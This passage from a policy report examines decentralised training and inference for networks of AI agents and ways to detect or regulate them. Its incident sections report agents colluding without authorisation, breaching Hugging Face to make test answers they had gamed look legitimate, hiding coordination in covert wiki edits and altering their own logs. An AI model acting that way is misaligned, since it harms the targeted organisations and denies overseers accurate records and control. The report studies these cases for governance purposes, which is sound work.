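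Unlike earlier volunteer projects, Covenant-72B rewarded participants through a blockchain, so they did not need to care about a public cause. It also replaced the exact duplicates those projects had used to check work with a validator, which could test whether an update improved the model's predictions on a small sample of text. The validator compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text, which helped expose people who copied someone else's work.

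However, each participant was expected to have at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are expensive data-centre chips, so a typical round used at least about 135 of them. Lidin and colleagues' run is good evidence that strangers with such chips can cooperate over normal internet connections, but not that people can do the same with home computers.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) come closer to that in *Agora*. Their company, Pluralis Research, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer GPUs, and a few of its own. Their system, also called Agora, divides the model into seven stages, and each machine holds only one. Training continued even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and it ran at 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

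Even Agora, the most open of these projects, has a central point of control. A service called the Authorizer decides which machines may join, although Avraham and colleagues call the run "permissionless". It can check each machine's hardware, connection, software and identity, and it assigns each one to a stage. Admitted machines can then recognise one another without its help, but their credentials expire, so the operator can remove a machine by refusing to renew them.

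The compute figures in the next table use the usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The table includes the Psyche project's Consilience run, which accepted only approved participants.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.3% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 0.6% |
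| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5% |

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the compute that triggers the EU's systemic-risk duties and less than a two-hundredth of the American threshold. It passed the threshold of about 10²³ FLOP at which the EU's lighter duties begin. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of all four runs, but none would be large enough to be banned. The Pluralis-8B run, at its average pace, would take about 42 years to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

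Much larger runs may be possible with better hardware and more money. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports a simulation in which training with 10²⁵ FLOP on sites below a proposed registration limit looked feasible for about $31 million of hardware.

The finished models are far from the frontier. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, slightly more than the 65.6 percent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Covenant-72B would also make a poor agent because its developers trained it on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, later extended to about 8,000, and agents often work with far longer texts.

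Anyone building an agent network today has little reason to train a model this way, because much stronger ones are free to download. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about seven times as much training compute as Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training would matter more if companies stopped publishing their weights. They also expect scattered hardware to suit the later stages of training, which need less communication between machines. If so, a network could improve a published model for one kind of task with far less compute than it would need to train a new one. The results from INTELLECT-2 leave some doubt about how well this works.

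## Running capable models on scattered machines

Scattered machines can run strong open-weight models, but when they share one copy of a large model over the internet, each agent usually writes only a few tokens a second. Storing a whole model on each machine avoids this network delay, but most home machines can hold only smaller, weaker models. An operator who wants thousands of fast, strong agents needs data-centre servers, which are easier to rent than to collect from volunteers.

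### Memory runs out before arithmetic

A machine that generates text quickly has to keep the model's parameters in fast memory. The space they need depends on how many bits store each one:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Users can round the parameters of a published model to 4 bits each, which saves space but can make the model somewhat worse. The last column of the table shows how many 24 GB graphics cards would then hold the model, with an eighth of each card left free for working memory.

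| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Cards needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | 1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 or R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 800 GB | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 67 |

Memory is a much bigger obstacle than arithmetic. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) calculated that one RTX 3070, a mid-range gaming card, could do the arithmetic for a token from the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in less than a second. Holding the model in memory at 16 bits per parameter would take 44 of those cards.

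Working memory adds to the total. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so it doesn't have to recompute them. According to Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), this cache takes about 0.82 MB per token for Llama 2 13B, or 3.35 GB for 4,096 tokens. At that rate, an agent working with 100,000 tokens would need 82 GB, three times as much as the model itself. Newer models store far less per token, but the cache still grows with the length of the text, and every agent needs its own.

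Memory speed matters as well as memory size, because the chip rereads the model's active parameters for each new token. When it processes several streams of text together, it can use each read for all of them. Prime Intellect calculates that an H100 needs about 295 simultaneous streams before arithmetic, rather than memory speed, becomes the limit. With a single stream, the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

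Mixture-of-experts models make the memory limit less strict. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model in the 750-billion-parameter class, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. The model uses only six of the 384 experts in each layer for any one token, so the laptop keeps most of them on its internal drive and loads them as needed. Generation pauses whenever a required expert is not yet in memory.

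A better-equipped machine can keep the whole model in ordinary memory and do part of the computation on its main processor. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) reports that such a machine ran DeepSeek-R1 at 21.5 tokens a second and Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, at 22.4. Both ran at 8 bits per parameter, so DeepSeek-R1 took up about 671 GB. That is far more memory than a normal home computer has, but one owner can buy such a machine and run the model without the internet.

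### Splitting a model into a chain

A model's layers run in sequence, so several machines can share one copy if each takes a consecutive group of layers. Each machine runs its layers and sends the intermediate result, a list of numbers, to the next. The last machine produces a token and returns it to the first, which can only then start on the next token. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism. The alternative, splitting each layer across machines, requires communication inside every layer and is impractical over the internet.

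The amount of data is small. For a single token, a model the size of GPT-3 sends about 24 kilobytes from one machine to the next. The delay is the problem, because every token has to pass through the whole chain:

tokens per second for one stream ≤ 1 / (steps × delay per step)

Sixteen cards in sixteen homes form a chain of 16 network steps, including the return to the first machine. If each step takes 50 milliseconds, each token takes at least 0.8 seconds, even with instantaneous computation. One agent can then write at most 1.25 tokens a second, a fortieth of the speed in the earlier example of ten thousand agents. A thousand-token answer would take about 13 minutes. The local machine that ran DeepSeek-R1 was about 17 times faster than this limit.

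Many agents can share the chain, because each machine can process a batch of streams together:

total tokens per second ≤ streams / (steps × delay per step)

With 64 streams, the same chain could generate up to 80 tokens a second in total, though each agent would still get only 1.25. This suits a network that makes thousands of separate attempts at a problem, but it doesn't speed up an agent that has to complete a long sequence of actions before a deadline.

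Extra streams also make each transfer larger. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this for the older model LLaMA-30B, split across three graphics cards. A batch of 32 streams sent 416 kilobytes at each step, which takes about 0.17 seconds on a home connection of 20 megabits a second. Communication between machines took 18 percent of the time inside a data centre and 57 percent when the machines were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

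Shorter chains are the simplest remedy. The *Parallax* system (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts as many layers as possible on each machine and keeps each chain within one region. If the delay per step fell from 50 to 10 milliseconds, the 16-step chain could generate 6.25 tokens a second. But shorter chains need machines with more memory, and regional chains need enough suitable machines near one another.

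A chain can also use speculative decoding to check several tokens in one trip. A small model drafts the next few tokens, the large model checks them together, and the system keeps the ones that pass. If four tokens passed on every trip, the 16-step chain could write up to 5 tokens a second. *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports speed-ups of up to about 2.6 times. However, its tests used models with 8 billion parameters on data-centre machines with very fast links, so the result is weak evidence about large models in people's homes.

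Drafting works poorly with large batches, because every stream then sends several candidate tokens at each step. Chen and colleagues' system, BloomBee, turned drafting off on all the slower connections they simulated. It compressed the data and divided the streams into groups, so a machine could compute for one group while sending another's results. On the slowest connection, these two changes raised total output by 76 percent. A network's operators may therefore have to choose between faster individual agents and more total output.

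### Measured speeds

In 2023, Borzunov and colleagues showed with their Petals system that strangers' machines could share the work of running a large model. In their real-world test, they ran BLOOM on 14 personal and university servers in Europe and North America. The Petals project later reported higher speeds for other models. Its successors include BloomBee, which extends Petals, and Mesh LLM, which McKelvey (2026) describes as a way to pool the machines people already have.

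| System and model | Machines | Connection | Tokens per second, one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, BLOOM 176B | 14 servers | Internet, two continents | 0.83 |
| Petals, Llama 2 70B | Shared by volunteers | Internet | Up to 6 |
| Petals, Falcon 180B | Shared by volunteers | Internet | Up to 4 |
| BloomBee, LLaMA-30B | 3 RTX 5090s | Slowed to 20 megabits a second | About 2 |
| Mesh LLM, Qwen 235B | 2 machines | Simulated delay of 5 milliseconds | 16 |
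| Mesh LLM, GLM-5.2 | 2 machines | Same set-up | About 10 |

BloomBee produced a total of 67 tokens a second across 32 streams, 1.76 times as many as Petals under the same conditions. Tong and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on seven machines with gaming cards, in separate data centres about 10 milliseconds apart, and completed about 0.4 requests a second. *DeServe* (2025) reports 6.7 to 12.6 times the output of an existing system on slow links. Like Chen and colleagues' work, it aims for high total output on tasks that can wait.

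The Mesh LLM figures come from one of its developers, who answered questions in *Mesh LLM*, a Hacker News thread posted by tionis. They are the most relevant figures for agents because GLM-5.2 is among the models that did well in the cyber tests. But the two machines were Apple workstations with 256 and 128 GB of memory on a local network, and the developer had compressed most of GLM-5.2 to 2 bits per parameter. The developer said that splitting a model between machines works well with the network delays found within a city but is "not super fast" across the world.

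Chains read faster than they write, because a model can process many input tokens at once. On the same 14 servers, Petals read up to 179 tokens a second. This helps agents, which usually read much more than they write. The security workflow that Provos ran with GLM 5.1 used about 27 million tokens per investigation. If a tenth of those were written one after another, the 16-step chain would need 25 days, and an agent writing 50 tokens a second would need 15 hours. An orchestrator that divided the writing among many streams could shorten this considerably.

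### When machines leave

A chain stops if any of its machines goes offline. If each of 16 home machines is online 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 16 are online together only 44 percent of the time. Keeping a second copy of each group of layers on another machine makes the complete model available 96 percent of the time, but doubles the number of machines.

When a machine leaves the network, its cached results are also lost. Borzunov and colleagues had the user's computer save what it had sent to each machine, so that a replacement could rebuild the cache. They tested this on a small version of BLOOM with a one-in-a-thousand chance that any transfer would fail. Over 1,024 tokens, the failures slowed their method from 10.7 to 7.8 tokens a second, and slowed a system that restarted after each failure from 15.5 to 0.5.

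When a machine fails, a backup can take over with little disruption. *GenomeOcean Anywhere* (2026), a system for models of genetic sequences, kept a copy of each expert on two machines. When the researchers shut down one machine mid-run, every remaining step succeeded, and keeping the extra copies added only 2 to 3 percent to the delay. Those models are not agents, but the same method should work for mixture-of-experts language models.

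Using strangers' machines also requires trust, because whoever runs part of a chain can try to read the text passing through it or alter the numbers before sending them on. The Mesh LLM developer said the project had no good answer to either problem yet and recommended private groups of trusted machines. Prime Intellect partly addresses tampering with a proof that a machine ran the model properly, though the proof does not hide the text. In a large public run, checking a proof took on average a twenty-fifth as much work as repeating the computation.

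### Whole models that exchange text

The looser design gives each machine a complete model and lets the agents send one another only finished text. An agent writing a 2,000-token report then waits for the network once, when it sends the report, instead of the 32,000 times it would wait on the 16-step chain. When a machine leaves, the network loses only that machine's unfinished work. Saving work, as in GitSwarm, would limit that loss.

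Gaming cards are fast enough for this. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tested cards with a 4-bit model small enough to fit on any of them. An RTX 5090 generated 889 tokens a second across 16 streams, or about 56 per stream, and 1,683 across 64 streams, or about 26 per stream. Splitting a model that already fits on one card can reduce total speed, even inside one computer. With 64 streams, two RTX 5090s generated fewer tokens a second in total than one.

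At 16 agents per card, 625 such cards could run ten thousand agents at the speed in the earlier example. Agents with long texts would need more cards, because their caches would fill the memory. On the cheaper RTX 5060 Ti, going from 16 streams to 64 raised total output by only 12 percent, and the average wait for the first token grew from under half a second to 37 seconds.

This speed requires a weaker model. Epoch AI estimates that the best models that fit on one RTX 5090 match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. On Epoch AI's general capability index, open-weight models of any size trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. Together, the two estimates suggest that limiting a network to one card per model puts it about two to eight months behind the best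 open-weight models, although they rely on different tests and periods.

A few months can matter a great deal for dangerous tasks, as Irregular's attack scenarios showed in the first half of 2026. In the team experiments, extra copies did little to help the weakest models. The looser design is much less of a disadvantage for fraud and disinformation, which depend more on volume.

A network can also combine the designs. Mesh LLM already lets a machine answer a request with its own model, pass it to another machine that has a suitable one, or join a chain of machines that together run a model too large for any one of them. An operator could have one strong model plan the work and many small ones search, read and test. The strong model would write relatively little, so running it on a slow chain might be good enough. But SwarmBench found that orchestrators were weakest at combining results,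 and better planning would not give the small models skills they lack.

### What Folding@home's devices could have run

Each agent in the ten-thousand-agent example uses 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP per second. At that rate, Folding@home's peak of 1.01 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would have been enough compute for about 270,000 agents. The network could actually have run far fewer, mainly because of memory limits.

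At its peak, the project counted about 280,000 graphics processors. Suppose each had 8 GB of memory, a plausible figure for gaming cards at the time, and could use 7 GB of it for the model. A 4-bit copy of DeepSeek-V3 would need 48 of them, so the whole project could have held about 5,800 copies. At 50 milliseconds per step, a chain of 48 machines takes 2.4 seconds per token. If each chain served 32 streams, the chains would together write about 78,000 tokens a second, as much as 1,600 agents from the example, though each agent would be far slower than those in the example.

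Larger batches would raise the total but need more memory. The comparison is also uncertain because newer cards are much faster at the lower-precision arithmetic that language models use, so the project's peak understates what they could do. Many older cards lack this advantage. They can store parameters at 4 bits but must expand them before multiplying. This saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. The project's 4.8 million processor cores would have been a poor substitute for graphics cards.

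Unreliable machines would reduce the number further. If each were online 95 percent of the time, a chain of 48 without backups would be fully online only about 9 percent of the time. The same cards would suit the looser design much better, because 8 GB can hold a model with about 14 billion parameters at 4 bits. Folding@home could therefore have supported hundreds of thousands of weak agents far more easily than a few thousand strong ones.

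### Volunteers, owners and renters

Many people already run open-weight models on their own machines. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* surveys publicly reachable servers that run Ollama, a popular program for hosting such models. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack separately counted about 25,000 of these servers in April 2026. Cisco had found 1,139 in September 2025 using the same search service. The counts exclude properly protected servers, so they show that hosting is widespread but don't measure its full extent. They are also not evidence that the servers form a network or that their owners would join one.

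Running a small model is very cheap for someone who already owns a suitable card. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* reports that the electricity to run OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on an RTX 5090 costs 0.5 to 3 cents per million tokens, depending on the workload. In Fort's experiment, a commercial service charged 11 cents per million tokens for a small model of this kind.

Chains lose this advantage if the operator has to pay for the machines. Chen and colleagues price a graphics card at $0.56 an hour. At the speed they measured, three of these cards running LLaMA-30B over slow links would cost about $7 per million tokens. One RTX 5090 at the same hourly price, running the smaller 4-bit model with 32 streams, would cost about $0.12 per million. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and precision. Still, AISI paid $46 for a full network run with GLM-5.2, a far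 stronger model than LLaMA-30B, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, though most of an agent's tokens are usually input, which is cheaper to process.

Renting also removes the need to recruit. The 625 cards for ten thousand small-model agents would cost about $350 an hour to rent at Chen and colleagues' price, or up to $1.6 million to buy. For agents as large as DeepSeek-V3, the earlier calculation gave 37 H100s at peak speed. If the chips reached a tenth of that speed, the operator would need 370, or about 46 servers with eight chips each. The operator could rent those servers from several companies in several countries, and each server could hold a whole 4-bit copy of the model.

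A public project has already gathered more hardware than that. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes a run in which contributors generated four million reasoning examples. They connected more than 1,250 graphics processors within three days. Many were gaming cards, but 736 were H100s or H200s in servers of eight. Prime Intellect's set-up for DeepSeek-R1, the largest model in the run, required either one eight-chip H200 server or two eight-chip A100 or H100 servers chained together. The contributors of those servers were more likely companies or renters than hobbyists.

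A network of strong agents is therefore unlikely to run on volunteers' computers. An operator with money would find rented servers faster, more reliable and easier to manage, and one with less money could run a smaller network on their own machines. The advantage of home computers is that no cloud company can watch the work or cut it off. That could outweigh the drawbacks for someone with a harmful purpose, particularly if small models were good enough for the task.

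## Detecting agent networks and regulating them by other means

People affected by an agent network may notice it even if it runs on machines that no cloud company can monitor. In 2026, large groups of OpenAI's agents twice used other organisations' systems without permission, and both times the affected organisation noticed before it knew who was responsible. Several alternatives to training thresholds could help a government find or restrain a network. But most place duties on a company that sells or runs something, and a network built on downloaded models may involve no such company.

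### Signs of a network

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much power and bandwidth they use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. They also have account and payment records. All these records can reveal a large customer, but they don't show whether the chips are running cooperating agents. A network that runs on home computers instead of rented servers leaves almost no such records.

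Agents that share work need somewhere to store it, but they send little data. In one of the 2026 incidents, about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files. At an assumed 5 kilobytes each, that is 350 megabytes, less than many downloaded films. An internet provider that monitored only traffic volume would miss it. Unless the network runs its own server, the owner of the service where the agents store their work has a better chance of noticing them, because many new accounts may write to the same place in similar wording.

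The clearest signs of an agent network are often its effects on targets. An intrusion can cause failed logins and unusual commands, and a fraud campaign produces complaints. But a network that searches downloaded software for flaws has no contact with a target until someone uses the flaws it finds.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of very hard security problems. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and formed a hierarchy. The agent that set up the board later passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, and the successor assigned jobs to the others.

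About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent found a way in, and within hours hundreds were using it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents had already learned to produce answers to a test without solving the problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate.

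Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. A handful of agents considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. The incident is strong evidence that agents can divide work and spread one agent's discovery without a human organiser. It doesn't show that the group could do something no single agent could, because nobody compared the group with one agent given the same time and computing budget.

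Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's detection software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that a combination of signals exposed the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It still couldn't tell which model was behind the attack, or even whether the model was open-weight.

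OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, as a customer worried about its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day staff found evidence that the company's own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) says that its security team discovered the activity internally, but by then Hugging Face had detected and stopped it.

OpenAI found that the agents had also used several public web tools and accounts on four other services. Each service held only a small part of the record. OpenAI's own records were not fully reliable, because the agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined.

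### The wiki incident

The other incident began earlier but took much longer to become public. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 24 May, agents working on web research tasks began posting links on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki. A moderator noticed on 2 June and removed what looked like spam. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, apparently to share answers and finish their tasks within a time limit.

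| | Hugging Face | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Main activity began | 8 July | 24 May |
| Affected site noticed | Week of 13 July | 2 June |
| OpenAI acted or received an alert | 19 July | Probably by 22 June |
| Public learned of the activity | 16 July | 4 September |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledged it | 21 July | After 4 September |

22 June is an inferred date. Activity on the wiki stopped that day, apart from a short burst in early July. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped after visits that independent researchers linked to OpenAI. About half the agents' accounts also had names that referred to the company. Without these clues, the researchers would have found it much harder to identify the operator.

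After the story broke, volunteers searched other sites for the same odd names and phrases, and one used his own AI agent to do it. They traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds were small, many were unconfirmed, and the volunteers couldn't link most of the sites to any company.

### Why these cases are an imperfect guide

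OpenAI ran all the agents, held their records and could switch them off. A network of open-weight agents might have hundreds of owners, each of whom would have to stop their own machines. Investigators would have to follow accounts and payments from one company to another, perhaps in several countries. A criminal operator would also be unlikely to let agents use names that pointed to their source.

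Other differences could make an open-weight network easier to notice. OpenAI's agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, with some token budgets far larger than its products allow. An open-weight network of weaker agents might make more mistakes and set off more alarms. The two incidents also can't show how often networks escape notice, because both were discovered.

### Inference thresholds

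An inference threshold would place a duty on whoever runs a model once its use passed a set amount of computation. Commercial providers could comply fairly easily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already count the tokens in each request, so Ansari rates this accounting as currently deployable. A regulator could then see that one customer was buying an unusually large amount of inference.

The rating comes from a review of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference. Ansari rates each on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and gives 15 the top rating. A top rating means that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, but it may still fail against someone trying to evade it. A second rater checked seven of the ratings and agreed exactly on five.

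Ansari separately judges how well the 20 mechanisms would work against different adversaries. The table shows how many are adequate against someone who uses a provider's model and against someone who deploys a model for others or for themselves.

| Adversary's resources | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Medium | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
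| High | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The operator of an agent network is a deployer. Ansari finds nothing adequate against the best-resourced deployers, largely because a state can run models on its own hardware, outside any provider's control. With open weights, a person with one gaming card can do the same on a small scale, so the bottom row may be the best guide even for operators with little money. Ansari's ratings cover commercial providers, and Ansari acknowledges that a model on an unconnected consumer machine has no shared monitoring at all.

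The main objection to an inference threshold is that the amount of computation is a poor indicator of its purpose. A limit low enough to cover the ten thousand agents in the earlier example would also cover a popular chat service. Ansari adds that better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit on inference, as they do training thresholds, and that many small deployments could match a large one without any of them reaching the limit.

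### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies could verify who their customers are, who owns them and why they want the computing power. Banks have similar "know your customer" duties. A government could use these records to trace a network that rents servers, and strong networks probably would rent them. Ansari rates basic account identification at AI providers as currently deployable. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates fuller checks on chip renters as near-term rather than currently deployable, mainly because companies would have to coordinate.

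That paper includes a proposal from Egan and Heim that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. This would protect privacy, but it works better for training than for agents.

Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at 40 percent of peak speed takes about 7 million chip-hours. The 370 H100s estimated earlier for ten thousand strong agents use about 270,000 chip-hours a month, so they would take more than two years to reach that total. A warning at a tenth of the total would come in less than three months. But if the operator split the chips equally among ten companies that didn't share records, no company would issue a warning for more than two years.

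Companies could also look for patterns in how customers use their chips. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, using data such as power consumption and network traffic. No one has systematically tested whether the software works when customers try to disguise what they are doing. Identifying training is also not enough to find agent networks, because a regulator would need to distinguish dangerous inference from ordinary inference.

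Goemans and colleagues think monitoring is most promising when it combines several signals. If software flagged possibly dangerous content from a customer whose use of inference had also risen sharply, a company might have grounds to inspect specific records. It could skip the inspection if the use fitted a verified customer's legitimate work. For customers who rent hardware and run their own models, inspecting content might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

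Privacy is the strongest objection. Ansari compares monitoring individual queries to communications surveillance, and says it is unclear whether European and American privacy laws would allow enough of it to be effective. Doctors, lawyers and journalists also use rented computing. The checks would probably also cost small cloud companies a larger share of their income than they would cost Amazon or Google.

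### Registering chips

With a chip register, a government would know who owns AI chips and where they are. Makers, sellers and owners would have to report sales and transfers. This could help inspectors find undeclared data centres, but the register wouldn't show what the chips were being used for.

Some researchers therefore propose that each chip count its own operations. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters that could do part of this, but they were designed for finding faults, and firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. Older chips would remain in use. A count of operations also can't show whether a chip is helping an agent attack a company or repair the company's software.

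Power meters and infrared images can reveal large unregistered data centres. But these methods can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing without further evidence, and no published study gives their false-alarm rate. A home with one or two graphics cards would not stand out.

The main difficulty is deciding which chips a register should cover. A register limited to data-centre chips would miss agent networks running on gaming cards, but including those cards would mean recording the property of millions of people who have never run an agent.

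### Duties for system builders

A regulator could also place duties on the people who turn models into more capable systems. Goemans and colleagues suggest this for builders whose system is much more capable than its base model, especially in programming, AI research or cybersecurity. The builder would test the whole system and reduce its risks. The model's developer could help by explaining what its own tests did and did not cover.

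This would cover some of what model tests miss, because a commercial builder knows how its agents work together and can measure what they gain by doing so. The regulator would learn about the system before or soon after customers started using it. Existing laws on product liability and data protection already give some builders similar responsibilities.

It is hard to identify the few builders who matter. A rule that covered every builder would burden makers of language lessons and customer-service tools. A scaffold's builder may also be a student who publishes free code, and a duty on that student can't control how others use their copies. This measure therefore helps most when an agent network's operator depends on a product from a known company.

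### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), whose proposal Goemans and colleagues discuss, suggest "entity-based regulation", which focuses on the companies that develop AI rather than on individual models. A regulator could examine a company's reporting channels, safety staff and internal reviews. Stricter versions would require companies to register or get permission to operate. A company might have to review its plans before letting a model reason for much longer or using a new scaffold, even if it had not trained a new model.

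The proposal fits the OpenAI incidents well. OpenAI was running its own agents internally and held most of the evidence. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident, but would not say when.

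Regulation could also make investigations more independent. OpenAI set the terms for the METR and Redwood investigation, which focused on about a week of activity. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, pointed out that such groups depend on companies for continued access and may not want to lose the companies' goodwill. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is much weaker for open-weight networks. A regulator could supervise the company that trains a model, but not thousands of people who download it. Licensing could also protect large companies from new competitors, who would find the paperwork harder to afford. It may encourage companies to follow procedures without reducing risk.

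### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier would link an agent to the person or company responsible for it. The operator would register the agent, and websites would check its identifier before letting it act. If the agent caused damage, investigators would know whom to contact. Goemans and colleagues propose combining identifiers with limits on what agents may access and common rules for how they communicate.

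Account names don't reliably identify agents. Many accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen them. A dependable identifier needs a cryptographic signature that a website can verify. Anthropic and Google already sign some of their models' reasoning or tool use, which lets them detect later changes. Ansari considers this one of the most robust mechanisms, though outsiders can't yet use the signatures to establish where an agent's actions came from.

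Someone who runs an open-weight agent controls its software and can leave out the signature that identifies it. Identifiers would therefore help only if websites refused unidentified agents, and even then an agent could pose as a person. To prevent that, websites might ask everyone to prove that they are human, which would harm people who have good reasons to remain anonymous.

### Conditions on releasing weights

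Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer decide who gets the model. Before release, a government could require tests, a delay while software companies repair flaws, the removal of some dangerous knowledge, or early access for trusted researchers. Zhipu AI voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and Moonshot AI voluntarily removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Tests of models could take networks of agents into account. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could achieve with a model in a given time. For an agent network, they might ask what someone could achieve with ten thousand agents in a month. Goemans and colleagues also want better tests of groups of agents, because agents can fail or cooperate in ways that tests of a single agent don't show.

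Trained refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. Ansari cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that further training can remove these refusals. A hosting company can keep an external filter, but people who run the model themselves don't have to use one. Testing or delaying a release, or keeping dangerous skills out of the weights, is therefore more useful than relying on the model to refuse.

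The objection is that defenders and researchers need strong open models too. After the attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse its logs with commercial models, but the requests were blocked because the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials and attack data in-house.

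This is only one case, but it shows a benefit that a restriction could remove. Vetted access to closed models might solve part of the problem, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, but such access would not let a company do all the work on its own machines. Many of the experiments on teams of agents also used open-weight models, which other researchers can download to repeat the work.

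Release conditions could also affect competition. Large developers can afford long evaluations more easily than small developers can, and businesses that build on open weights would become more dependent on a few closed providers. One country's rules would have limited effect if developers elsewhere published similar models. Chinese companies developed most of the strong open-weight models discussed above.

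### Export controls

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work once weights are public, but only at chokepoints where a government can still block access.

A hosted model has such a chokepoint. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including people inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. This stopped foreign access but also cut off Americans, whom the directive was not meant to exclude. A company could not disable a model that people had already downloaded.

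Governments can also control access to chips because chips are physical goods. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, with the duty to comply falling mainly on makers and sellers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, officials can't easily verify how a buyer uses the chips. Buyers can also get around the controls by obtaining chips through other countries, and they may be able to rent chips abroad or combine weaker ones.

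These weaknesses matter more for agent networks than for the largest training runs, because a network needs far fewer chips. Export controls could make a very large network more expensive, or limit how many networks a government could run, but they probably wouldn't prevent a small group from starting a network.

### Preparing the targets

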